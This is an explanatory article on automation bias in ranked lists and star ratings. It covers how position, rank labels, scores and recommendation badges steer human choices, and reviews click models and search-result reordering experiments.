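# Automation bias from ranked lists and star recommendations: how system rankings steer human choices

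## What the effect is and how it is measured

Booking sites, search engines, hiring software and AI assistants rank options before a person chooses among them. People tend to choose the first option, sometimes even when they can see a better one. This is partly sensible, because a decent ranking usually puts a good option at the top. It is harder than it looks to measure how much of the tendency goes beyond sensible reliance on the ranking.

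A traveller needs a hotel room for one night, and a booking site lists five hotels. The Alder is at the top, with "#1" beside its name, 4.7 stars and a "Recommended" badge. The Birch is third, with 4.5 stars and no badge, but it is cheaper, closer to the station and free to cancel. The traveller cares about all of these things and the page shows them, but the traveller books the Alder.

The site's page is a ranked list, a set of options in an order that a system chose, with its best estimate first. It gave the traveller four cues that people who discuss the subject often confuse. The first is position, which for the Alder is the top of the list. The position effect is the change in an option's chances that comes only from where it stands in the list. The "#1" is a rank label, an explicit statement of place. The label usually matches the position, but if the traveller re-sorts the page by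 price, the "#1" hotel may appear fourth. The stars are a score, a number or row of symbols that shows how good or how likely a system or other users judge an option to be. A score also shows the size of the gap between options, which their order does not. A hotel rated 4.7 is nearly equal to one rated 4.5 but well ahead of one rated 3.1, though the order is the same in both cases. The badge is a recommendation mark, which singles out one option and does not distinguish among the other four.

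Designers tend to give all four cues to the same option, so researchers cannot tell from a site's own booking figures which of them affected people's choices. They have to vary the cues separately, for instance by moving the badge to the third hotel or by removing the labels and keeping the order. Position is the one cue that designers cannot remove, because even an alphabetical list has a first item.

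### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence. The idea comes from aviation. Airlines and regulators had automated much of the flight deck because human error caused so many accidents, and some researchers began to ask how the new aids affected the people using them. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) warned in *Electronic Checklists* that a checklist that kept track of skipped items might solve some problems and create others. Kathleen Mosier then ran a series of experiments with the psychologist Linda Skitka. In *Automation*, a final report for NASA on this work, Skitka divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to point it out. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary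 evidence from another source.

Both kinds of error can occur on the hotel page. If the Birch is the better choice for this traveller, booking the Alder is a commission error. If the system doesn't warn about a building site next to the Alder and the traveller overlooks the reviews that mention it, that is an omission error.

Later definitions put more emphasis on error. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, describe people who favour automated recommendations over their own judgement even when more accurate information is available. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, likewise describe users who rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Over-reliance means following a system more than is justified by its accuracy compared with one's own.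 A person can therefore benefit from accepting a system's suggestions unchecked, without over-relying on it, if the system is nearly always right. The opposite error, which Romeo and Conti call algorithmic aversion, is rejecting a system's advice more than its record justifies.

Two related terms are automation complacency and trust bias. Automation complacency usually means poor monitoring of a machine. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found it where several tasks compete for an operator's attention. They built a single model to cover complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate problems. Trust bias is specific to ranked lists, and means choosing a higher-placed option over a better one that the person also looked at, because the system placed it higher. A traveller who read both descriptions and deferred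 to the order shows trust bias, but one who never scrolled down to the Birch does not.

Anchoring, an older concept that is not specific to machines, is the tendency for people's judgements to shift toward a value they saw beforehand. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of United Nations countries that were African was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among participants who got 10 and 45% among those who got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

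The same paper describes an experiment closer to the problem of lists, in which high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there, so the first numbers had too much influence on their estimates.

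The wheel's number carries no information about the right answer, so any shift toward it is bias. A hotel's star score is usually informative, so a judgement that moves toward it may become more accurate. To show anchoring on scores, an experimenter needs to know how far the judgement should have moved.

### Why the top option's share proves little

Suppose the traveller, working alone, finds the best of five hotels 60% of the time, and the system ranks the best hotel first 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent and spread evenly across the other four hotels. Even without seeing the ranking, the traveller will pick the system's first choice 45% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Both find the best hotel in 42% of cases (0.6 × 0.7), and both make the same mistake in another 3%. A booking log in which 45% of customers took the top-ranked hotel would therefore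 be consistent with a ranking that influenced nobody. The overlap grows as the traveller and the system become more accurate, and reaches 100% if both are always right.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, find that two common measures in research on AI advice ignore whether the person or the system was right. The agreement fraction is how often people's choices match the system's, and the switch fraction is how often people change an initial choice after seeing the system's. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example of how much accuracy can vary at the same rate of following. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, they reach 100% accuracy if they override only its mistakes, but 33.3% if they override only correct advice. The rate determines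 accuracy only at the extreme, as when people always follow the AI and are therefore exactly as accurate as it is.

Researchers have four main remedies, and each has a price.

Random order breaks the link between a hotel's position and its quality. The researcher shuffles the five hotels for each participant, so that every hotel appears in every position about equally often. If position had no influence, each position would draw about 20% of the choices, even if one hotel was much better than the rest. A share above 20% for the top position is a position effect, provided each hotel keeps its own stars and badge wherever it appears. If the top position always gets the badge, the experiment can't separate the effect of the badge from that of position. Shuffling also makes the list a poor guide to quality. Participants who notice this may stop deferring to it, and the result would then understate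 how far people follow a ranking they have some reason to trust.

Planting errors avoids this problem by keeping the system mostly good. The researcher puts a worse option first on a few occasions and counts how often people take it. Skitka's first experiment did this with a simulated flight task. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the evidence against each wrong instruction was on the screen. Planted errors have to be rare, or participants learn that the system is poor, so there are few trials to count. Another problem with lists is that some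 people would have picked the worse option anyway.

A comparison group that sees no ranking deals with that problem. Its members choose from the same five hotels, preferably shuffled because they have to appear in some order, and the effect is the difference between the groups. The other half of Skitka's students had no aid. They missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, against 2.44 for students with the aid, so general inattention cannot explain the misses. The students with the aid still gave more correct responses over all 100 events, a benefit that would not have shown up if only planted errors had been counted. Skitka could not make the same comparison for commission errors, because students without the aid had no advice to follow. The comparison is easier with lists, because a person who sees no ranking can still choose the Alder.

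Group averages do not show which people changed their minds, however, so many researchers have each participant choose alone before showing them the system's choice and letting them revise their own. This is a form of the judge-advisor framework. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the framework began in research on advice between humans and spread to studies of AI-assisted decisions, which surged around 2020. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide first in this way. Recording the first choice makes two better measures possible. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when their first choice was wrong and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first choice when it was right and the system was wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the system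 initially agreed, which removes the overlap problem. However, the procedure differs from ordinary life, where travellers usually see the ranking before they form a view. Someone who has just committed to the Birch may be harder to persuade than someone who has not.

### When following the ranking is right

With the same two accuracies, 60% for the traveller and 70% for the system, every booking falls into one of five cases.

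| Case | Calculation | Share of all choices | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick the best hotel | 0.6 × 0.7 | 42% | – |
| Both pick the same wrong hotel | 0.4 × 0.3 × ¼ | 3% | – |
| Only the system is right | 0.4 × 0.7 | 28% | 51% |
| Only the traveller is right | 0.6 × 0.3 | 18% | 33% |
| Both are wrong, on different hotels | 0.4 × 0.3 × ¾ | 9% | 16% |

The system and the traveller disagree 55% of the time. When they do, the system's pick is the best hotel in about 51% of cases, the traveller's in 33%, and neither in 16%. A traveller who knows only these accuracies should always choose the system's pick, which raises their chance of getting the best hotel from 60% to 70%.

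This sensible policy scores very badly on some of the usual measures. Nearly half of the switches end at a wrong hotel. In 18 of every 100 bookings, the traveller switches from the right hotel to a wrong one, and relative self-reliance is zero. A researcher who looked only at those 18 bookings would report a severe bias.

The traveller has no reason to defer once the system is the less accurate judge. If the system is 60% accurate, it matches the traveller. If it is 50% accurate, the traveller's pick is best in 46% of disagreements and the system's in 31%, so the traveller should keep the original choice. The exact percentages depend on the assumption of independent errors, but the threshold does not. Cases in which both are right count equally toward each one's accuracy, so whichever is more accurate overall must also be right more often when they differ. It can be hard to tell which side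 of the threshold one is on. Skitka's students, on average, estimated the aid's reliability in announcing events at about 81%, when it was 94%.

Real travellers also know some cities better than others. Suppose this traveller is right 90% of the time in familiar cities and 30% in unfamiliar ones, with half the trips to each, while the system is right 70% of the time everywhere. The traveller's average is still 60%, but they do best by trusting their own judgement in familiar cities and the system elsewhere. They are then right 80% of the time and side with the system in about 67% of disagreements. A traveller who always sides with the system over-relies on it and is right 70% of the time.

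Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this reasoning into a general definition. A person's reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final choice = AI's choice | AI's choice ≠ person's choice)

The appropriate level is the γ of a rational decision-maker who has the same information and wants the highest expected payoff. A person above that level over-relies, and a person below it under-relies. Guo and colleagues also measure how much each departure reduces the payoff, since deferring to a slightly worse adviser does little harm. They separate the loss from following too often or too seldom from the loss from following in the wrong cases. A traveller who sided with the system in 67% of disagreements, but chose them at random rather than by city, would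 have the right reliance level but only 67% accuracy, 13 points below what was possible.

The second kind of loss can be much larger than the first. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. There, the AI was so much better than the participants that people who had its help would have done better by always accepting its verdict.

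## Why people choose the top option: attention, trust and anchoring

A traveller may book the first hotel listed on a booking site because they never looked at the others, because they trust the site's order, or because the hotel's 4.7-star rating raised their own valuation of it. These three explanations (attention, trust and anchoring) predict different responses when the site changes its page, so experiments can help separate them.

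### Attention

The simplest explanation is that people don't look at everything. Researchers who study web search express this in the position model, which splits the chance of a click into two parts:

Pr(click) = Pr(the person looks at that place) × Pr(the option appeals to someone who looks)

The position-based click model assumes that the chance of someone looking at an option depends only on its place in the list, while its appeal depends only on the option itself. *User Browsing Models* (Srikant, Basu and colleagues, 2010) traces the idea to *Predicting Clicks*, a paper on search advertising by Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno. Richardson and his co-authors proposed measuring attention by showing people the same result in different places and comparing the click rates. Researchers still build on the model, as in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026).

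Suppose the booking site lists only two hotels, the Alder and the Birch. Every traveller looks at the first entry, and 60% also look at the second. The Alder gets a click from 30% of the travellers who look at its entry, and the Birch from 40% of those who look at its entry. If the Alder is listed first, 30% of all travellers click on it and 24% click on the Birch (0.6 × 0.4). If the Birch is first, 40% click on it and 18% click on the Alder (0.6 × 0.3). The Alder is less appealing, but it gets more clicks than the Birch when it is listed first, even though nobody has misjudged either hotel.

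In the cascade model, people read down the list without skipping anything and stop at the first option that satisfies them, so the number who reach the second place depends on what is in the first. If the Alder is first, 70% of travellers go on to the Birch, and 28% of all travellers click on the Birch (0.7 × 0.4). If the Birch is first, 60% go on to the Alder, and 18% of all travellers click on the Alder (0.6 × 0.3). The 18% matches the position model only because the Birch happens to leave 60% of travellers unsatisfied.

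The two models give different predictions when the hotel above the Birch changes. If that hotel appeals to 90% of travellers, the proportion of travellers who click on the Birch falls to 4% in the cascade model but stays at 24% in the position model. The models also differ in how the order affects the total number of clicks. In the cascade model, 58% of travellers click on one of the original two hotels whichever comes first, so the order affects only which one they click on. In the position model, moving the Birch to the top raises the total from 54 to 58 clicks per 100 travellers.

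*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell et al., 2008) tested four hypotheses about how position affects clicks by altering the order of results on a major search engine. The cascade model, in which users read down the list and stop at the first result they click, best explained clicks near the top. A simple decline in attention down the list fitted the data poorly, as did the idea that some users click the first result indiscriminately. This counts against blind clicking as the main cause of the position effect, at least on a search engine in 2008.

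People do not follow the cascade model exactly. It allows only one click per search, a limit that later models relax, and it implies that nobody looks past the option they click on. Joachims, Granka and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, recorded the eye movements of students using Google. The students generally read from top to bottom, but in 57% of the cases where they clicked on the first result, they had already looked at the second.

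Click logs don't record attention, so researchers have to infer it. Srikant and colleagues give the example of people who search for a particular camera. Some want to buy it now and will find several of the adverts useful, while others only want to read about it and will ignore them all. Clicks on neighbouring adverts will then be correlated even if everyone looks at every advert.

To test this, Srikant and colleagues took adverts that had a click somewhere below them, assuming that a person who clicked lower down had already looked at everything above. They divided each advert's clicks by the number they expected. This ratio was 2.69 times as high when the person had also clicked on something above the advert as when they had not. Attention cannot explain the difference if everyone had looked at the advert. Earlier researchers had modelled such differences as effects of attention alone,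 so their estimates of attention partly reflected what people wanted.

In both the position model and the cascade model, people choose on merit among the options they have looked at, without deferring to the system. If attention were the whole explanation, the position effect would disappear once people had to look at every option.

### The cost of looking further

The attention models describe where people stop looking, but not why. An obvious reason is that looking takes effort. Someone who takes the first option that is good enough, without searching for the best, is satisficing. In economists' more exact version, people keep looking as long as the expected gain outweighs the effort.

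Suppose a traveller has found a hotel worth $85 to them, and the next hotel on the list is equally likely to be worth $100 or $60. Opening its page gives the traveller a 50% chance of gaining $15. Otherwise they lose only the effort, because they can still book the one they found. The expected gain is $7.50. If opening and reading the page takes $5 worth of effort, the traveller should look. If it takes $10 worth, perhaps because the hotel is far down the page, they should book the hotel they have, even though there is a 50% chance that the next one is better.

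The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the general rule in 1979. Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, apply it to ranked lists. Each unopened option has a reservation value z, which is the value a person would need to have in hand already to be indifferent between opening the option and stopping. It solves the equation

c = E[max(u − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of opening the option and u is what the option turns out to be worth. In the example, z is $90 when looking costs $5, because a 50% chance of gaining $10 is worth $5. It is $80 when looking costs $10. A person who searches as well as possible opens the option with the highest z first and continues in descending order. They stop when the best option found so far is worth more than every remaining z, and then take that option.

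On this account, people should read further down a list when the choice matters more. If all the hotel values in the example were twice as high, the expected gain from looking at the next hotel would be $15, and the traveller would look even at a cost of $10. The attention models do not predict this. In the position model, the chance of looking at each place in the list is fixed, regardless of how much the choice matters.

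Weitzman's rule assumes that shoppers can see something of every option from the start and only have to decide which to open. In Greminger's model in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2021), shoppers instead start with the first few products and repeatedly choose between opening one and scrolling down to discover more. The theory behind the model appears in *Optimal Search and Discovery* (2019). A low price cannot attract shoppers who have not scrolled far enough to see it, so cheap and appealing options gain the most from a higher place. Greminger finds the same pattern in randomly ordered search results on Expedia, a travel site. Demand also falls with position under Weitzman's rule, but not because shoppers stop before they reach the lower products.

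People may also skip a lower option because they expect it to be worse. Suppose the traveller with the $85 hotel believes that the site puts good hotels near the top, and that the next one therefore has only a 30% chance of being worth $100. Looking still costs $5, but the expected gain is now $4.50, so the traveller stops. A higher cost of looking would have led to the same booking.

### Trust in the order

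The trust explanation is that people treat an option's rank as evidence of its quality. Jameson, Willemsen and colleagues (2015), in *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems*, suggest that people who know they are getting a recommendation ask some of the same questions they would ask about a human adviser, such as whether the source is credible. Trust can affect both which options people look at and how they judge those options.

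Fong and colleagues designed an experiment to separate trust of the first kind from the cost of looking. Their 961 participants each chose one product from a list of ten, and repeated this for ten lists of new products. Every product had a bonus visible on the list, which averaged 20 points, and a hidden bonus, which averaged 40 points and appeared only after a click. Each click cost a point, and every 400 points earned a dollar. One group saw the products in random order and knew it. The other two groups got no explanation of the order. One of them also saw a random order, and the other saw a list where products with higher hidden bonuses mostly came first.

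The group told that the order was random had no reason to trust it, but still favoured products near the top. Moving a product down one place reduced its chance of a click about as much as taking 0.3 points off its visible bonus. If every click took the same effort, these participants should have started with the product with the highest visible bonus, but they did so in only 44% of rounds. Fong and colleagues attribute the remaining position effect to the effort of looking, which they take to include scrolling and the habit of reading from the top. This explanation depends on participants having understood and believed the notice about the random order.

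In the group with the informative order, moving a product down one place had the same effect as taking away 0.55 points. Fong and colleagues fitted a search model to the choices and estimated that the effort of searching explained 35% of the gap in click rates between the first and tenth places, and that beliefs about where the good products were explained the other 65%. Most of the position effect in this group therefore came from justified trust in the order.

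The participants seem to have learned this trust during the experiment. In the first round, the position effect was about the same in all three groups. People who saw a random order without explanation never behaved measurably differently from those who knew the order was random, so there was no sign that participants had brought a general trust in rankings from shopping sites. This is some evidence against the idea that people defer to any ordered list by habit, but it is limited, because a list of products worth points does not look much like a real shop, and people may save their trust for sites they know.

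People also kept trusting the ranking after it stopped being informative. In a second experiment with 3,533 participants and lists of twenty products, Fong and colleagues switched some people from an informative order to a random one without telling them. Their stronger preference for the top persisted, and they took several rounds to adjust. This complicates the use of random order as a remedy, because a researcher who briefly shuffles the results on a real site will measure the effect of the effort of looking together with whatever trust users had already built up.

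Attributing the whole position effect in a short experiment to the effort of searching can overstate the harm from a bad ranking. Fong and colleagues considered a site that moves the two worst products to the top. Under that assumption, the change would reduce consumers' net benefit by 3.3%. In a model where people could learn to avoid the top places, the loss would be 0.84%.

Position had little influence on choices among the products that people had opened. When participants opened at least two, they chose the one with the largest total bonus 93% of the time. INFORMS's *Do we really buy those ‘Top-Rated’ deals when we shop online* (2018) describes a similar pattern in field data, where position affected what shoppers looked at but in many cases had no additional effect on what they bought. Points are easy to compare, though. A traveller may be unsure which of two hotel descriptions is better,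 and the order can then have more influence on the judgement itself.

That influence is trust bias. Joachims and colleagues used the term after their eye-tracking study, in which students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, then put it into a formula. The position model assumes that people correctly judge every option they look at. Agarwal and colleagues allow for mistakes, and let the chance of a mistake depend on the place:

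Pr(click at place k) = θₖ × [ε⁺ₖ γ + ε⁻ₖ (1 − γ)]

Here θₖ is the chance that a person looks at place k, and γ is the chance that the option there is relevant (for a hotel, that it suits the traveller). A person who looks clicks on a relevant option with probability ε⁺ₖ and on an irrelevant one with probability ε⁻ₖ. If ε⁺ₖ is 1 and ε⁻ₖ is 0 at every place, the formula reduces to the position model. If people trust the order, ε⁻ₖ is higher near the top.

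Suppose the Alder hotel suits 30% of travellers and the Birch suits 40%. Every traveller looks at both and clicks on any hotel that suits them. They also click on an unsuitable hotel 20% of the time if it is listed first and 5% of the time if it is second. With the Alder on top, 44% of travellers click on it (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), compared with 43% for the Birch (0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6). The Alder gets slightly more clicks even though it suits fewer travellers and everyone has looked at both hotels. Without these extra clicks, which represent trust in the ranking, the figures would be 30% and 40%.

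The formula can be shortened to αₖγ + βₖ, where βₖ is the click rate an option would get from its place even if it suited nobody. In the example, βₖ is 0.2 for the first place and 0.05 for the second. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that this "trust bias model" covers more than trust. It also captures declining attention if αₖ + βₖ falls from one place to the next, and options that users cannot see if the sum is zero beyond some point. A good fit to click data is therefore not enough to show trust, and βₖ is the part to examine.

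Agarwal and colleagues fitted both models to logs of people searching their own Gmail and Google Drive accounts in May 2018. The model with trust terms predicted later clicks better than the position model in all three data sets. People who looked at a relevant result rarely passed it over, wherever it ranked. Clicks on irrelevant results were much more common near the top, especially in Google Drive. The model with trust terms also gave higher estimates of how often people looked at lower results. If the higher estimates are right, some of what the position model treated as inattention to lower results was actually trust in higher ones.

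However, nobody observed what these users looked at or what they were trying to find. The model estimated attention, relevance and trust together, from clicks and from features of the searches and files. Shuffling the results would not have separated these effects, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. A shuffle gives the average click rate for each position, but a low rate could mean that few people looked or that those who looked were selective. Accidental clicks would also resemble trust if they happened mostly near the top. Still, the correction seems to capture a real effect. In a live test on Gmail with about 100 million searches per method, it raised the click rate by 0.33% relative to a ranking that used a correction based on shuffled results.

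### Anchoring on the score

Position and trust in the order would matter even on a page without any numbers. Anchoring, as it applies here, needs a score. The traveller sees the stars, and their own valuation of the hotel moves toward them. A simple way to write this is as a weighted average:

final valuation = (1 − w) × own valuation + w × score

Suppose the traveller has read both descriptions but seen no stars, and would rate the Alder 4.0 and the Birch 4.1. The site shows 4.7 stars for the Alder and 4.5 for the Birch. If the traveller gives the stars a weight w of 0.4, the ratings become 4.28 and 4.26, and the Alder moves ahead. If w is 0.3, the Birch stays ahead by 0.01 points. Star scores this close can change the choice only if the traveller was nearly indifferent. If the Birch had 3.1 stars, its rating at w = 0.4 would fall to 3.70, and the stars could overturn a much clearer preference.

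If anchoring is at work, the size of the gap between scores should therefore matter, whereas trust in the order depends only on which hotel is higher. The effect of the score should also persist when the traveller re-sorts the page by price. The Alder drops to fourth place and fewer people may look at it, but its 4.7 stars should still raise how much they value it.

Anchoring is harder to separate from trust in the score, because the formula above may also describe someone giving an informative score its due weight. If the traveller knows the number is uninformative, as with Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, sensible trust would set w to zero, but anchoring would not. Experiments in which people see altered star ratings come close to this test if the researchers know how much weight the ratings deserved.

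The weight a traveller gives the score probably also depends on how settled their own view is. Jameson and colleagues note that people often develop their criteria while choosing. A traveller who knows they want to be near the station can rate the Birch on that basis, while one who has not decided what matters has less of an opinion to weigh against the score.

### What each explanation predicts

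All of these causes can affect the same person during one booking, so an experimenter has to remove one and see how much of the effect remains. Fong and colleagues did this for trust by telling people that the order was random. The table gives predictions for four such changes. Each entry describes the top option's advantage beyond its merits, on a page where that option normally also has the highest score. In the last column, people judge every option before they see the system's order or scores.

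| Explanation | Order is random and people know it | People must inspect every option | Scores are hidden | People judge first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Remains | Disappears | Remains | Disappears |
| Cost of looking | Remains if lower places take more effort to reach | Disappears | Remains, and may grow because less on the page draws people to lower options | Disappears |
| Trust in the order | Disappears | Shrinks to trust bias, which is small if quality is easy to judge | Remains | Shrinks, with switches mainly by people who are unsure |
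| Anchoring on the score | Goes to the option with the highest score, wherever it stands | Remains | Disappears | Shrinks, because people have already formed a valuation |

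## Laboratory experiments that change the order of a list

If people follow a ranking because they trust it, they should keep following it for a while after someone secretly makes it worse. Researchers have tested this mostly with web search, because a program between the browser and the search engine can rearrange the results. The participant thinks the order is Google's, but the best result may be second or tenth.

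### Swapping the top two results

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, asked students ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and tracked their eyes as they searched Google. One group saw Google's own order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page of about ten results in reverse. None of the students suspected any manipulation. Only 16 of the 22 students gave usable eye recordings, which left small groups of six with the normal order and five with each of the others.

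Separate judges compared how relevant the results looked. The table covers searches in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results. The first two columns of figures count clicks on the more relevant result, and the last counts clicks on the first result when the judges rated the two equally relevant.

| Order shown | Better result first | Better result second | Results equal |
|---|---|---|---|
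| Google's own | 19 of 20 | 2 of 7 | 9 of 10 |
| Top two swapped | 15 of 16 | 7 of 17 | 11 of 14 |

If order made no difference, the first two columns would be about the same and the clicks in the last would split evenly. One objection to the top row is that Google usually puts its top two results in the right order, so when the judges preferred the second result, it may have been only slightly better. The swapped order addresses this by putting Google's top result second, where it should often be clearly better than the one above it. Students did choose the better result more often in that case, but 10 of the 17 clicks still went to the worse one above it.

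These counts come from about a dozen students, each counted several times, so a few people with strong habits could account for much of the pattern. The counts also don't show whether a student looked at both results, as trust bias requires. The same group's eye-tracking showed that people who clicked on the first result had often not looked at the second, so some of the clicks on a worse first result were probably due to inattention rather than trust.

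Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank on Web Search*, come closer to isolating trust, because they report how many people looked at the best result as well as how many clicked on it. Their 18 participants, aged 18 to 50, each did 12 searches on MSN Search, Microsoft's search engine at the time. Half the searches were for a particular website and half were for a piece of information. Guan and Cutrell moved the best result to a different place each time. The table converts their percentages into people out of 18.

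| Place of the best result | Website: looked | Website: clicked | Information: looked | Information: clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 14 | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | 7 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the searches for information, 17 people looked at the best result when it was second, but only 6 clicked on it. When it was fourth, 16 looked and 3 clicked. People looked at the best result for about as long as they did in the website searches, and often spent a while on it before clicking on something else. This is the clearest evidence of trust bias in the search experiments. Lower in the list, the main problem was inattention, since only four people looked at the best result when it was eighth.

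In the website searches, by contrast, when the best result was in second place, 16 people looked at it and 15 clicked it. A searcher can usually recognise the right homepage from its title and address, but a short extract seldom shows whether a page contains a particular fact. People seem to use the order mainly when they can't tell which option is better. This fits the result of Fong and colleagues, whose participants rarely chose the wrong product when they could see point totals.

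It is less clear that the participants made a mistake. A wrong click on a search result takes a few seconds, and trying the top result first is reasonable if the search engine is usually right. The participants did expect good results, with an average agreement of 5.8 on a seven-point scale that they would find what they wanted in the top five. But they spent more time on the tasks when the best result was lower in the list, so the habit slowed them down here.

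### Reversing the whole list

Reversing a list is a harsher test, because it puts the worst result first and the best last. Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, paid 30 science undergraduates in Dublin to answer 16 computer-science questions, such as who invented the programming language Java. The students used an imitation of Google that all of them believed was real. It returned some lists in Google's order and others in reverse.

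In the normal order, the most relevant of the ten results got 70% of first clicks. At the bottom of the reversed list, it got 10%. The least relevant result went from 2% of first clicks at the bottom to 41% at the top. Order therefore mattered a great deal, but relevance also affected clicks, since the top place got 70% of first clicks when it held the most relevant result and 41% when it held the least relevant.

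Keane and colleagues asked 14 other students to rank the results in shuffled lists, and the students' average rankings agreed closely with Google's (r² = 0.91). The students in the main experiment could probably have recognised the better results too if they had read them all.

Keane and colleagues lean towards satisficing, rather than trust, as the explanation. On this reading, even the least relevant of ten results may look good enough to click on. Two earlier findings by O'Brien and Keane support this. The same bias appeared in a plain text list, which lacked the look of a search engine that people might trust. A highly relevant result also drew more clicks when many irrelevant results followed it than when fairly relevant ones preceded it, as one would expect if people stop early.

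Satisficing does not easily explain why some people in Guan and Cutrell's experiment looked at the best result in second place and then clicked on another, because someone who takes the first acceptable option has no reason to inspect the next one. Keane and colleagues did not track eye movements, so their data can't show whether trust or satisficing was responsible. The most likely explanation is that trust affects the choice among the few results that people compare, and satisficing keeps them from reaching the rest.

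People react to a badly ordered list even when they don't realise that someone has tampered with it. When Joachims and colleagues (2005) reversed the results, students looked at more of them, and the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked less, 0.64 times per search compared with 0.80. The extra effort did not fully make up for the worse order. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports that students examined the degraded lists more closely but still succeeded less often at their tasks. This is not independent confirmation, since all five researchers on the 2005 paper also worked on this one and both studies used the same three orders.

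About ten years later, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018) independently repeated the design of Pan and colleagues in Germany, with 25 students and new questions. Their paper, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, replicated the earlier findings on how people look at results pages. Students spent an average of 37.6 seconds on a reversed page, compared with 16.5 seconds on a normal one, and they paid as much attention to the first two places when these held Google's ninth and tenth results as when they held its top two.

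Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, 55% when it was second and 50% when it was last. The last figure is five times what Keane and colleagues found. Schultheiß and colleagues also estimated the effects of position and relevance using the F statistic, which compares the variation a factor explains with the variation left unexplained. Position had the larger F for looking (7.5, against 3.6 for relevance), while relevance had the larger F for clicking (33.7, against 8.3 for position). Position still had a statistically significant effect on clicks, so the replication weakens the earlier finding about trust but does not overturn it.

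Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that search users had become more skilled, or that their students, mostly from library and information courses, knew more about searching than most people. The tasks may matter at least as much. In half of them, students had to find a particular website, and Guan and Cutrell also found that people were good at recognising the right result in this kind of task. The students couldn't type their own queries, so anyone who disliked the top results had to read on, whereas the Dublin students could search again. The relevance ratings may also slightly overstate the effect of relevance, because the students rated the results themselves after clicking, and some may have given higher ratings to results they had already chosen. Pan and colleagues used outside judges, who avoid this problem but may not share the searcher's view of what is relevant.

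### Adding a rank label

All of these experiments changed an option's place, but a rank label can influence people even when nothing moves. Jinseok Chun and Richard Larrick tested this in *The Power of Rank Information*, which the American Psychological Association summarises in *Ranked lists skew decision-makers' choices toward top option* (2021). They analysed basketball records in one study and ran six experiments with more than 3,600 online participants in total.

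In one experiment, people chose among six restaurants that had ratings out of five for food, service and overall quality. When they saw only the ratings, 30% chose the restaurant with the highest overall rating. When they also saw each restaurant's overall rank, 42% chose it. The participants knew that the ranks came from the overall ratings, which they could already see, so the ranks added no new information about the restaurants.

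The score was identical in both groups, so anchoring on the score can't explain the extra 12 points. The effect doesn't depend on the words "number one" either, since it persisted when the labels ran from "#3" to "#8" and the best option shown was ranked third. Chun and Larrick found similar effects when people chose a gym, a drain cleaner or a job candidate.

Their explanation is that the top-ranked option gets more attention. Participants spent more time reading about it. In a 2026 interview for *Choiceology*, a podcast from the brokerage Charles Schwab, Larrick described a memory test in which people remembered the details of the top-ranked option best. When ranks were shown only for the overall rating, they could not accurately recall which restaurant had the best food. Memory is an indirect measure of attention, but *Who's on First* describes a similar pattern in seven studies of rankings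 of people, in which participants paid more attention to higher-ranked competitors and remembered them better.

This inattention differs from that in the search experiments, where people fail to reach the lower options. Here, people have a small table in front of them, and the label draws their attention to one corner of it. The same could happen to a traveller comparing five hotels on one screen, without any scrolling.

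People may instead be reasonably treating the label as a hint about what matters. If restaurants are ranked on overall quality, for example, people may infer that overall quality should guide their choice. Larrick reports that the effect also appeared when the ranks applied to a single attribute instead of the overall rating. This result fits the attention and hint explanations equally well.

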